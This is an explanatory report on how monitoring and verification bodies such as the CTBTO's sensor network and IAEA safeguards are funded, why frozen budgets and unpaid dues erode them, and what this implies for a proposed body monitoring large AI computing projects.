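# How long-lived monitoring and verification bodies are funded, why they run out of money, and what this means for monitoring large computing projects

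## What monitoring costs and who pays for it

A monitoring body is an organisation or programme that regularly checks whether states, companies or vessels keep to a rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to confirm that no state has diverted material to weapons, and fisheries authorities track fishing boats by satellite to see whether they stay out of closed waters. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would create a similar body to monitor large computing projects, meaning the data centres and chip clusters that companies use to train and run advanced AI. Any monitoring body needs a mandate, the legal decision that allows it to exist and operate, sometimes for a fixed period. It also needs money every year, which its funders can usually stop providing.

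### Why monitoring has no final bill

A rule against diverting nuclear material, or against fishing in a nursery ground, has no end date, so the cost of checking it continues indefinitely, unlike the cost of building a bridge. Even after twenty years of clean inspections, inspectors still have to check whether the rule was followed in the twenty-first.

Public works can also catch up after a lean year. A road authority that skips resurfacing one summer can do twice as much the next. An inspector who returns after a year's absence can count what is on the site and may find traces of what happened in between, but can no longer observe it directly.

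How much of a gap in its records a monitoring body can repair depends on what failed. A vessel monitoring system is a device on a fishing vessel that reports its position to the authorities, together with the service that carries and receives the data. *Tracking Fishing Vessels Around the Globe*, from the Pew Charitable Trusts, recommends that each device store at least 100 positions to send later if it loses its signal. With hourly reports, that covers about four days. If the signal returns within that time, the device can fill the gap, but after a longer break some positions may be lost. A device that loses power has no stored positions to send for the time it was off. If a device fails, Pew recommends that the crew report positions by hand, ideally at least every four hours, and return to port if it cannot be made to work again. Reports made by hand are weaker evidence because the authorities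 have to trust the crew, which the device was meant to make unnecessary.

Gaps in monitoring can also do more damage than their length suggests, because a violator can choose when to act. Funding troubles at international bodies are often public months ahead, so a state or company that wanted to break a rule could wait until inspectors cannot travel.

### Running costs and replacement costs

Operating cost is the money a body needs every year to keep monitoring going, such as salaries, data links, maintenance and travel. Recapitalisation means replacing or rebuilding equipment that has reached the end of its working life. Recapitalisation is easier to postpone, because unpaid staff notice within weeks, while a sensor usually doesn't fail as soon as its rated life ends. By the time it does fail, the official who postponed the purchase may have left.

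The mix of costs differs between kinds of monitoring. Inspection depends heavily on people. Mayhew and Kirsten report in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that the agency's director general has capped staff costs at 75 per cent of its regular budget since 2022. Equipment and communications make up more of the cost of vessel tracking. In 2017 Pew put the price of a standard onboard unit at about $1,000 or less. There are also charges for satellite airtime, which depend on the size of each message, the number of vessels and how often they report, and for a contractor to store and display the data. Vessels report between once and 24 times a day, and an authority that wants more frequent reports must pay for the extra airtime for as long as it wants them.

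A body can partly choose how its spending divides between capital and running costs. An authority that runs its own tracking servers has to buy them and later replace them. One that rents a hosted service has no capital outlay and instead pays a regular fee, which covers the supplier's cost of owning the machines. Renting makes replacement harder to postpone, but it also lets the supplier cut off the data if the authority does not pay.

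Replacing equipment that costs K and lasts L years requires setting aside K/L each year, so $100 million of equipment that lasts ten years needs $10 million a year. This is a minimum, because it ignores rising prices. At 3 per cent inflation, the same equipment costs about $134 million by the tenth year, while ten flat deposits of $10 million add up to $100 million, or about $115 million if the savings earn 3 per cent. With that interest, raising the deposit by 3 per cent each year, starting with the first, closes the gap.

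### An approved budget and cash in the bank

When members approve a budget, they give the body permission to spend, but the cash arrives later, when they pay. Even a body with an adequate budget can therefore have too little cash to pay its bills when they are due, which is called a liquidity shortage.

In 2026, the amount the United Nations could safely spend in any given month depended on large transfers from its members, whatever its budget allowed. Members owed $3.3 billion for that year's regular budget and had paid 51.4 per cent of it by 30 April. This was slightly more than officials expected, yet the organisation's top management official warned that the cash would last only to mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). Large payments then came in, including $725 million from the United States for the regular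 budget in September, as Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports.

Monitoring bodies usually keep a working capital fund, a cash reserve for paying bills until contributions arrive. Under the financial regulations of the United Nations (2013), the organisation may draw on this fund while it waits for dues and must repay it as soon as they come in. The same member states that owe the dues also advance the money for the fund, on the same scale. Such a fund works well when members pay late, but if they refuse to pay, it can cover the shortfall only once because the body has no money to refill it.

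Saving up is hard because many bodies must credit any cash surplus (money left over at the end of a budget period) back to their members. A director who underspends in year three to replace sensors in year ten may find that the savings have gone back to the member states. An equipment fund needs its own legal basis to be exempt from this rule. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) describes how the United Nations' refund rule covered even money that members had never paid, until the General Assembly in mid-2026 suspended that part of the rule for a four-year trial.

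### Who pays, and who can stop paying

Most treaty bodies are funded mainly by assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of the budget that member states pay according to an agreed scale. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) explains that the United Nations scale reflects the size of each country's economy and some other factors. The United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget, while the least developed countries each pay at most 0.01 per cent, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026).

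Assessed contributions that are overdue are called arrears. Under the 2013 United Nations regulations, contributions are due within 30 days of the request or on the first day of the year, whichever is later. Any balance still unpaid on the following 1 January counts as one year in arrears. Payments go first to the working capital fund and then to the oldest debt, so a state with arrears can pay a full year's contribution and still owe money for the current year.

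Assessed contributions are compulsory in law, but no one can collect them by force. At the IAEA, a state more than two years behind can lose its vote, Mayhew and Kirsten note, but that may not matter much to a government that has already decided not to pay. Any member can therefore stop paying, and the damage depends on its share. The United States paid the United Nations nothing in assessed dues in 2025, according to RTÉ. By 30 September 2026, 141 of the 193 member states had paid that year's regular dues in full, but India's delegate told the budget committee that a single state owed over 90 per cent of the arrears, Business Standard reports. The size of the largest share is a much better guide to how secure the funding is than the number of countries that pay.

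A voluntary contribution, also called extrabudgetary funding in budget documents, is money given beyond the compulsory share, often for a purpose the donor chooses. The donor can stop giving at any time, except for what it has already signed an agreement to give. The money also may not be usable where the shortage is. For example, money for humanitarian relief does not pay the salaries in the UN's regular budget. In January 2026 the UN Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse" only weeks after the United States had pledged $2 billion for the UN's relief work, as Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* recounts.

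Gifts without a stated purpose are rarer. Under the 2013 United Nations regulations, they count as miscellaneous revenue, which reduces what the members owe, so the donor would save other governments money without funding any extra work.

Voluntary funding could also make a monitoring body less independent, since a donor that pays for particular inspections might influence where inspectors go. Mayhew and Kirsten write that the IAEA must pay for safeguards inspections from its regular budget, while donors may support research and training.

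Some monitoring bodies get all their money from one government's budget, usually through an annual vote in its legislature. They have no dues to collect, but the legislature, or a finance ministry in a bad year, can end their funding in a single decision, and they have no other funder to offset the loss.

An industry fee is a compulsory charge on the monitored companies or vessels that pays for the monitoring. Owners may also bear part of the cost in other ways. Pew notes that either the vessel owner or the authority buys and maintains the tracking unit, depending on local arrangements. A regulator that issues licences can make payment a condition of the licence, which gives it more power to collect than any international body has over a member state. But the government that set the fee can lower or abolish it, perhaps after industry lobbying, and the income falls when boats leave the fishery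 or firms close, even if the remaining ones need just as much monitoring.

A monitoring body can also draw income from an endowment, which is capital it invests so that it can spend the return. No payer can stop this income by withholding an annual payment, but poor markets can reduce it and a governing board can spend some of the capital. Probably the most common obstacle is raising the large initial sum, which donors may never provide.

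### What a frozen budget loses

A monitoring body can lose buying power even if all its members pay on time and no one votes to cut its budget. Under zero nominal growth, the budget stays at the same figure each year, so inflation reduces what it buys. With annual inflation i, the budget keeps 1/(1 + i)^n of its buying power after n years. At 3 per cent inflation, it loses about 26 per cent in ten years.

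| Yearly inflation | Lost after 5 years | Lost after 10 years | Lost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 18% | 33% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 62% |

The loss falls first on spending other than salaries. Suppose a body spends 75 per cent of a frozen budget on staff, keeps every post and raises pay by 3 per cent a year. In the tenth year, salaries exceed the entire budget, leaving nothing for travel, data links or equipment. Real organisations cut posts before they reach that point.

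Zero real growth, a budget raised only in line with inflation, is supposed to preserve buying power. The World Health Organization (WHO) is not a monitoring body, but its *Proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999) explains the method and shows how it can fall short. The secretariat starts from the last approved budget, adds expected inflation at headquarters and in six regions, and corrects for exchange rates. Members had approved less than that sum, and over 12 years the shortfalls added up to 21 per cent of buying power. The headline budget rose by 29 per cent over roughly the same period, which looked like growth from outside, while regular-budget posts in WHO's established offices fell from 2,889 to 2,617.

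Other UN organisations faced similar budget pressure to WHO. In 1993, a committee of UN system officials restated that governments insisted on zero real growth and sometimes also wanted organisations to absorb part of the inflation and currency losses, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Jointly financed activities*.

A budget that keeps up with prices can still fall short if the workload grows. If the number of sites rises by 3 per cent a year and the real budget stays flat, the money for each site falls by 26 per cent in ten years. A frozen budget with 3 per cent inflation and a steady workload produces the same loss. If the budget is frozen and the number of sites also rises, the real loss per site is about 45 per cent.

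### Four ways to fail

Monitoring bodies fail most visibly when their money stops. A large payer withholds its dues, a legislature removes a budget line, or a supplier cuts off a data link over an unpaid bill. This can happen within months, leaving staff waiting for cash even though the body's legal authority is unchanged.

A body can also run short of money much more slowly, as its funding shrinks while its work grows. This can happen without any hostile decision, through a series of budgets that each look reasonable. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) describes this pattern across the UN, where mandates keep expanding while funding becomes more conditional and more dependent on what donors want. The Secretariat has already lost 3,116 posts, and in October 2026 the Secretary-General proposed a 2027 budget 1.2 per cent below the previous year's,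 as allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports.

A body can also close while it still has money, because its mandate ends, and a better funding design does not prevent this. If the mandate runs for a fixed period, opponents only have to block its renewal, whereas they would have to win a vote to abolish a body with an open-ended mandate.

Finally, a body may continue to exist without doing its work. It keeps an office, a director and an annual report, but its inspectors do not travel, its sensors have stopped working, or nobody looks at the data. The other pressures can cause this. When cash is short, managers tend to pay existing commitments such as salaries and leases, and cancel upcoming inspections because those are the easiest to cut. This will not show up in budget figures, since the money may be arriving and being spent as planned. Better evidence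 would be the number of inspections carried out, the share of equipment still sending data, and the time it takes someone to follow up an alert.

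## Nuclear test monitoring and the cost of replacing old stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion underground, underwater or in the air. It has spent almost thirty years building the network and has nearly finished. Many of the early stations are now due for replacement, but members have frozen the budget that has to pay for the new ones.

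### A network ahead of its treaty

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine of them have not. The United States and China signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The CTBTO is therefore still legally a preparatory commission. The signatories set it up in November 1996 to have the monitoring system ready when the treaty takes effect. Its task continues until then, so opponents cannot end it by blocking a renewal. Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the organisation, said in EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that the CTBTO was basically running the network as if the treaty were in force.

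The test-ban treaty organization's main limitation is that it cannot yet send inspectors to a suspicious site. This matters now because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the United States has accused China and Russia of very low-yield testing, and explosions that small might go undetected without inspections.

According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the full network will have 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the organisation had certified that 293 stations and 14 laboratories met its technical requirements.

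| Type of station | What it picks up | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, with data sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Of the remaining 28 stations, eight were awaiting certification and two were under construction. Work had not begun on the other 18. All stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which processes it and makes the raw measurements and its analysis available to every state that has signed the treaty.

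### Who pays for a station

The CTBTO's main income is assessed contributions from treaty signatories, including those that have not ratified. Part of that money goes to the stations, and at the end of 2025 the organisation had contracts for testing or post-certification work at 151 of them.

For auxiliary seismic stations, by contrast, the treaty requires the host state to pay for regular operation and maintenance, including physical security. These stations make up 37 per cent of the planned network, so the rule keeps substantial costs out of the common budget. It works best where the station belongs to a larger national or scientific network that already has a maintenance programme. The CTBTO says the cost has been a significant challenge in developing countries without such a programme.

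Donors have covered some of the difference. In 2025, Italy and the European Union paid for work that restored data from two stations in Indonesia (CTBTO, *Voluntary Contributions*, 2025), and a station in Kazakhstan also resumed operation. The CTBTO bought new equipment for stations in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. It also asked auxiliary station operators to update their equipment inventories. This suggests that its own records were incomplete, so it may not know what is wearing out at stations whose upkeep it doesn't pay for.

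Some host countries have national programmes for the work. A contract notice reposted by SAM Daily (2021) describes a US Defense Department programme that operates and sustains most of the American stations. The programme supports one of six assurances connected with the original effort to get the treaty through the Senate, and it has continued even though the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

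### Stretching the life of old equipment

The CTBTO has kept replacement costs down by using equipment for longer than planned. It first replaces parts that fail often or whose failure would shut down a station for a long time, and it keeps reliable parts in use past their planned lives. This is sensible when money is limited, because a part that lasts 15 years instead of 10 costs a third less per year. Regular inspections, repairs and upgrades can extend equipment life further, as *The sustainment of the IMS Hydrophone Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT* (Haralabus, Stanley and Zampolli) explains for the undersea stations.

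The savings last only while the old parts keep working. The CTBTO now says it is "not viable" to keep operating equipment past its useful life. In her 2025 talk *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, Pérez Campos, the director of the division that runs the network, used the term "technical debt", which software engineers use for postponed work that makes later work harder. She measured replacement by counting revalidations, the reviews the CTBTO carries out after a station changes an important part. Her chart shows 273 certified stations but only 60 revalidated ones. Most of the network had apparently never been through a major replacement, though some of those stations were fairly new and not overdue for one.

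In a separate talk, *The development of a long term strategy*, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025) reported that 36 per cent of stations were at the recapitalisation stage of their life cycle and 51 per cent were in ordinary operation and maintenance.

The pace of replacement in 2025 looks slow beside those figures. The CTBTO worked on 62 recapitalisation projects that year and completed 13, at 11 stations and on two systems for detecting radioactive gas. At 11 stations a year, it would take about 27 years to reach all 293 certified stations, and electronics rarely last that long. However, one year is a small sample, and many of the other 49 projects may finish soon.

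Stations also tend to need replacing in groups, because many were installed within a few years of each other. According to Pérez Campos, the CTBTO had 180 facilities installed when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and 252 when it tested another in May 2009. That is 72 more in 31 months. At the 2025 rate, renewing that many would take about six and a half years. An annual budget that covers average replacement costs can still fall short when many stations wear out at once.

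Waiting for equipment to fail is a poor way to spread the cost of replacing it. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar advise against it because a station could then send no data for a long time. They also warn that spare parts are running low, that specialised suppliers may disappear and that old equipment costs more to maintain. If enough stations fail, analysts could miss an important event or locate it less precisely.

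Twenty-two of the network's stations detected North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, and the centre in Vienna could place it within an area of 880 square kilometres. For the 2017 test, 134 stations detected the explosion and the area shrank to 109 square kilometres. Part of the improvement came from the larger explosion, which measured magnitude 6.1 compared with 4.1 in 2006. A decaying network would probably still detect a test as large as the one in 2017, so it is likely to first lose the ability to detect small explosions and locate tests precisely.

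### The sustainment plan

In 2023 the CTBTO's secretariat proposed a two-stage response it calls "sustainment". The first stage set out what the network needed in 2024 and 2025. For the second, staff estimated needs over the twenty years from 2026. They divided each type of station into working parts and estimated how long each part would last, using manufacturers' figures, advice from station operators and two decades of failure records. They applied average costs to the parts and spread the spending over the twenty years.

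During 2025 the secretariat presented member states with detailed options and costings, which also covered training and the treatment of auxiliary stations. Any change to how those stations are treated could move costs from host states to the common budget. The annual report gives no amounts. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar say only that the estimate suggests a "critical funding gap" and that updating the funding strategy is urgent. Without a published total, outsiders cannot tell whether the gap is closer to 5 or 50 per cent of the budget.

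If the money doesn't come, they expect the CTBTO to rely more on host countries' own resources and on voluntary help. This arrangement has already left some auxiliary stations broken, and it would then extend to other stations. It might work well in Australia or Norway, but a monitoring network also needs stations in countries whose governments are poor or have other priorities.

Some members want to do more. *Sustaining the International Monitoring System*, a 2025 paper by Belgium, France, Germany and ten other states, called the work a critical step for the credibility of the moratorium on nuclear testing. The United States, China, Japan and Russia were not among the 13 states.

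### Twelve years without a cable

The hydroacoustic station HA8, at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, shows how long a repair can take. It has two groups of underwater microphones, North and South, each with its own cable to land. In March 2014 the northern cable broke 189 kilometres from shore, more than 1.5 kilometres deep. *Naval Oceanography Assists International Monitoring System* (Turfitt, 2017) reports that a US Navy ship surveyed the seabed in early 2017 to find out whether the cable could be repaired or replaced. The CTBTO ordered a new cable section in 2025, and the first data reached Vienna on 17 June 2026.

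The repair needed a specialised ship, which hooked the cable, cut it and brought each end to the surface. Technicians on board tested the microphones before joining in the new section and found that they still worked after 12 years without power. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* credits the United States and the United Kingdom with providing the resources, and Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia with additional support. It does not explain how much of the delay was due to money and how much to the difficulty of the work.

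HA8 kept its certification throughout. The annual report counts all 11 hydroacoustic stations as certified at the end of 2025, although half of HA8 had by then sent no data for more than 11 years. The number of certified stations can therefore stay the same while equipment fails.

The CTBTO's announcement doesn't give the price of the repair. The nearest available comparison is the full rebuild of another hydroacoustic station, HA4 in the French Southern Territories, for which the United States pledged up to $25.5 million, according to the CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*. HA8 avoided a rebuild, which the CTBTO treats as an argument for repairing old stations where possible. That seems right for a broken cable, although the repair succeeded partly through luck, since nobody knew for certain whether the microphones had survived until the crew connected them. The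 repair also left the original microphones, now 26 years old, in place.

Six of the 11 hydroacoustic stations use undersea cables. These are the most expensive stations in the network and the hardest to sustain, according to Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz. Rebuilding all six at $25.5 million each would cost about $153 million. The underwater parts last roughly 20 to 40 years, so the CTBTO would need to set aside between $3.8 million and $7.7 million a year. Fewer than 2 per cent of the planned stations could therefore need between a sixth and a third of what the CTBTO spent in 2025 from its Capital Investment Fund, which serves the whole organisation and spent $23.5 million that year. This estimate is rough, because the sites differ and the pledge dates from before the CTBTO completed the hydrophone network in 2017. It also leaves out the equipment on shore, which lasts only about five years.

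The CTBTO is developing undersea stations in separate modules, which may make repairs cheaper because a ship could replace one failed part without rebuilding the rest. The design still needs testing.

### A frozen budget and a one-off surplus

In late 2025 the CTBTO's members adopted zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which kept the 2026 budget at the 2025 level of $139.3 million. The 2026 budget consists of $80.6 million and €58.7 million. Much of the organisation's spending is in Vienna, so budgeting in both currencies protects it when the exchange rate moves. The $139.3 million total counts each euro as one dollar, so it understates the budget's dollar value whenever the euro is worth more than a dollar.

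If inflation is 3 per cent a year, the same budget will buy 5.7 per cent less in 2027 than in 2025, a loss of about $8 million in 2025 prices. To keep up with prices, the budget would have to rise to $143.5 million in 2026 and $147.8 million in 2027, a total of $12.7 million more than members have approved for the two years.

Members did provide some extra money from a $26.1 million cash surplus left over from 2022 and 2023. They gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it, of which $9.9 million went to sustainment and $2.3 million to training and similar work. This was useful because it turned savings into replacement equipment. But 3 per cent inflation would take almost exactly $12.4 million from the budget over the two years. Together, the two decisions gave the CTBTO about enough to maintain its buying power until the end of 2027, with nothing extra for the backlog. The surplus can also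 be spent only once, whereas the loss of buying power carries over into every later budget unless members make it up.

A similar surplus may be harder to find next time, because less money is coming in. By the end of 2024, the CTBTO had collected 95.4 per cent of that year's assessed contributions in dollars and 93.4 per cent of those in euros. By the end of 2025, it had collected only 84.3 and 83.5 per cent of that year's contributions. If the 2025 assessments matched the budget, about $22 million was still unpaid, counting each euro as a dollar. The organisation left $5.3 million of its general fund unspent that year, which covered only part of the shortfall.

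The CTBTO is not in the kind of cash crisis that the United Nations faced in 2026. Its fixed-term staff rose from 312 to 325 during 2025, and fewer than 5 per cent of posts were vacant on average.

### When the largest payer falls behind

The CTBTO had a dispute over American dues once before. In May 2007 the United States lost its vote because it had not paid in full within a year of being billed. It owed $38 million from the years since 2002. Its annual dues were then about $23 million, and the CTBTO's budget was about $100 million (The Washington Times, 2007).

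The debt grew partly through policy and partly through carelessness. In 2002 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, began withholding about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections, a small part of the dues. In 2006 the State Department asked for only $14 million, citing general budget cuts. It meant to ask for more the following year but missed an internal deadline. Congress then approved $14 million, but the money did not reach Vienna in time to save the US vote, and officials could not clearly explain why.

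Losing its vote had little effect on the United States, which continued to receive data from the stations, and most of the political appointees dealing with the matter seemed unconcerned. A bar on hiring Americans at the CTBTO mattered more in practice because it reduced American influence inside the organisation. Intelligence officials also had a reason to want the bill paid, because the CTBTO could put stations in countries such as China and Iran, where the United States had little access. That argument is probably more persuasive to a reluctant government than the loss of its vote.

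The dispute did not cause a permanent break. The United States later made its HA4 pledge, then the largest single contribution of its kind the CTBTO had received, weeks after a pledge of equipment and services worth $8.9 million. The network also kept growing, by about a quarter, from about 240 stations in 2007 to 301 installed at the end of 2025. The budget grew by about 1.9 per cent a year over the same period, probably more slowly than inflation, though exchange rates make the comparison approximate.

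American payments are again the main uncertainty. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) shows that by 31 December, 104 states had paid that year's dues in full and 20, including the United States, had paid in part. China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Russia had all paid in full, so the United States probably owed most of the unpaid money. Under the rule that applied in 2007, if the United States still owed money a year after being billed, its vote would again be at risk.

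By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid their 2026 dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid in part, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States was in neither group, so it had paid none of its 2026 dues. Payments had slowed over the summer, as the CTBTO's list for 21 June already showed 91 states paid in full.

A government's support for the treaty does not closely predict whether it pays its dues. Egypt and Israel have not ratified, yet both had paid in full by August 2026. Russia paid its full 2025 dues two years after revoking its ratification. A government can also value particular stations without wanting to pay for the organisation that connects them. The United States has withheld dues while helping to repair HA8, and it also made a voluntary contribution in 2025.

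### Whether tsunami warnings help pay the bills

The sensors that detect nuclear tests also detect earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and whales. Twenty-two states had signed agreements with the CTBTO by the end of 2025 to use its data for tsunami warnings, most recently Cuba and Peru. Universities and research institutes held another 28 contracts, which give them data for free.

These civil uses have brought in some money. The Indonesian stations that Italy and the European Union helped restore also supply data to the country's tsunami warning system. In 2025, 13 states argued for sustainment in a paper whose title mentioned the network's services to the whole international community. Civil uses give a government a reason to keep a station working through long periods without nuclear tests.

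States with tsunami agreements also seem somewhat more likely to pay. Pérez Campos and the annual report together name 21 of the 22 states. By 23 August 2026, 14 of these 21 (67 per cent) had paid that year's dues in full, compared with 49 per cent of the other signatories. The difference is weak evidence that the agreements encourage payment, because the group includes Japan, France, Australia and other wealthy countries that would probably pay anyway. The United States also has an agreement but had paid nothing by that date.

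Seismic and undersea stations also help with tsunami warning, but radionuclide stations, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear, do not. After North Korea's 2006 test, a station near Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive traces that confirmed the test, according to the CTBTO's account in The Washington Times. A disaster agency has little reason to pay for that station. Civil uses have brought the network supporters and a few repairs, but they did not stop members from freezing the budget, and some of the stations that benefit least from them are among the most important for enforcing the ban.

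## Nuclear safeguards inspections and dependence on a few payers

The test-ban network consists mostly of equipment, whereas the IAEA's nuclear safeguards depend on inspectors who travel to reactors, enrichment plants and fuel stores. Members have frozen the budgets of both organisations, but the IAEA also relies on two governments for almost half of its regular budget. In 2026 it nearly ran out of cash while waiting for its largest contributors to pay.

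### How the safeguards budget is set

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which include inspections, environmental sampling and other checks. In 2022 the IAEA applied safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

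The IAEA plans its budget two years at a time. A board of 35 member states reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation to the General Conference, which includes every member. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* explains that the board then divides the cost using a scale that the General Conference sets according to United Nations principles. The scale adjusts each country's share for its debt and population.

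Safeguards have no compulsory income of their own and share the IAEA's regular budget with work on nuclear safety, power, medicine and farming. In 2022 they received about $161 million out of $418 million, or 39 per cent. That is at most about $124,000 for each facility or location, including the cost of analysis and support in Vienna. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million of a €442.1 million regular budget for 2026, still 39 per cent.

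The share is hard to raise partly because many members value the agency mainly for its development work. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) found that poorer member states insisted on a balance between spending on safeguards and on technical cooperation, the programme that helps them use nuclear technology. An increase for inspections could therefore require a similar increase for technical cooperation.

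### The Geneva Group and zero growth

In the 1960s, the membership and costs of international organisations grew rapidly. The main Western contributors began to consult each other about holding costs down, and became known as the Geneva Group. In the 1980s the group started to impose zero real budget growth across the United Nations system, and this later became zero nominal growth. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, 2026) recounts this history. It is a critical article by John Carlson and John Tilemann, who both know the agency well. Tilemann was chief of staff to two of its former heads.

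GAO's *Nuclear nonproliferation and safety* reported in 1993 that budget limits and unpaid dues had made the safeguards programme difficult to fund. A 1998 GAO report examined a new, stronger safeguards system that the IAEA expected to introduce at no extra cost. GAO predicted that if the system did cost more and the budget limits stayed in place, the IAEA would probably ask the United States for large voluntary contributions.

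GAO recommended that the State Department reconsider its support for zero real growth at the IAEA. GAO recorded that the department carried out the review, but that the executive branch decided not to exempt the IAEA from zero nominal growth, which had by then become the practice.

That looks like an expensive choice for the United States, which paid about a quarter of the regular budget in 2022. At that share, raising safeguards spending by $10 million would cost it $2.5 million, or $5 million if members also added $10 million for technical cooperation and split it the same way. Funding the same work voluntarily costs the United States the full $10 million. The policy makes more sense when considered across many organisations, because exempting one would encourage others to ask for the same. The United States also keeps more control over money it gives voluntarily.

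The IAEA's budget has sometimes grown in nominal terms. Members approved a revised budget for 2023 to offset part of that period's high inflation. For 2026 and 2027, the agency proposed zero real growth, but members agreed only to zero nominal growth, which kept the budget at its 2025 level.

The IAEA puts the difference at 3.8 per cent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. The budget would have been about €16.8 million higher in 2026 and, because the increases would have compounded, about €34.2 million higher in 2027. The agency found €4.4 million in efficiencies to offset part of this. If verification bears a proportional share of the loss, it will have about €20 million less over the two years, and its €171.4 million in 2027 will buy about as much as €159 million did in 2025.

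Meanwhile, the IAEA's safeguards work is growing. The agency applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities, and it expects both to rise rapidly if governments keep their promises to triple nuclear power capacity. It cannot control how many reactors they build. GAO adds that new reactor types may need inspection methods that are complex and expensive to develop. More remote monitoring should reduce travel somewhat, but the savings would have to be large to offset both inflation and the extra sites.

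### Why donors cannot buy more inspectors

The IAEA's programme for 2026 includes €159.4 million of operating work that the regular budget does not cover and that needs donors. This is 27 per cent of the operating work the agency hopes to do outside technical cooperation. The shortfall is proportionally much larger for capital spending. Members' compulsory contributions to the regular budget provide €6.0 million for major infrastructure in 2026, while another €28.2 million, more than four-fifths of the total, depends on donors. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how much safeguards equipment lacks funding.

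Much of the voluntary help for safeguards comes through national support programmes, which provide cash and help in kind. The United States, 22 other countries and the European Commission run them. In 2022 the American programme was worth $31 million and answered more than 100 specific requests, such as those for technical experts. The United States also spent more than $103 million on activities such as safeguards research at its own laboratories. The IAEA may later adopt the results, but it cannot use that money to cover a shortfall.

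Voluntary contributions have not reduced the IAEA's dependence on its largest payer, the United States. A few countries gave the agency $118.5 million in voluntary cash in 2022, according to GAO. The trade newsletter WTTL, citing the State Department, puts all American contributions that year at $211.5 million. About $105 million of this was compulsory dues, so the United States gave roughly the same amount again voluntarily. The two totals may count in-kind help differently, but most of the voluntary money was probably American. A US budget schedule, OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, lists another $95 million for the IAEA, though this does not show that the money has been paid.

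According to WTTL's summary of GAO's findings, the IAEA's policy is not to pay inspectors from voluntary contributions, so the regular budget limits how many it can employ. If that budget is frozen and the cost of an inspector rises by 3.8 per cent a year, the same money pays for about 7 per cent fewer inspectors after two years. Managers can avoid this by cutting other spending, such as travel, but cutting travel limits the work inspectors can do.

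Donors can offer cameras, software or an expert's services, but the agency still needs its own staff to visit sites and judge what they find. New equipment may save some inspection time, but it needs maintenance for as long as it is in use. If the donor does not pay for that maintenance, the gift adds to the agency's operating costs while its budget is not growing.

Staff turnover makes the limit worse. Using figures for 2004, GAO warned of a "looming human capital crisis" because many inspectors and safeguards managers were due to retire within five years. It would be sensible to hire replacements early so they could work alongside the people leaving, but this means paying two salaries for one job for a time, and the agency's policy rules out using a donor's money for the second.

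The policy does protect the agency's neutrality, which Carlson and Tilemann fear donors could weaken. Iran's recent complaints suggest how an inspected government might use doubts about that neutrality. In November 2026 Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and stressed that the IAEA must keep its work confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If the United States also paid the inspectors' salaries, Iran would have a much stronger argument for keeping them out.

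Putting more of the donors' money into the regular budget would be a better solution. But the United States and other large contributors would have to give up their control over how the agency spends it, and their past decisions suggest they don't want to.

When GAO questioned the IAEA's reliance on donors for nuclear security, which includes protecting material from theft, the State Department acknowledged that such funding is "voluntary, unpredictable, and often comes with conditions", according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Studies IAEA Nuclear Security Funds*. The department still expected the agency to rely heavily on donors because the regular budget for the work was so small.

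### Paying for inspections in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA had to check those limits on top of its ordinary safeguards work in the country. This was a large new task, and it came when the main contributors wanted to hold budgets down.

The IAEA met such demands partly with voluntary contributions. Carlson and Tilemann say the agency relied more on donors because complex work, such as safeguards in Iran and earlier inspections in Iraq, arrived while budgets were shrinking. In 2016 GAO named finance among the challenges the agency faced in verifying the Iran nuclear deal.

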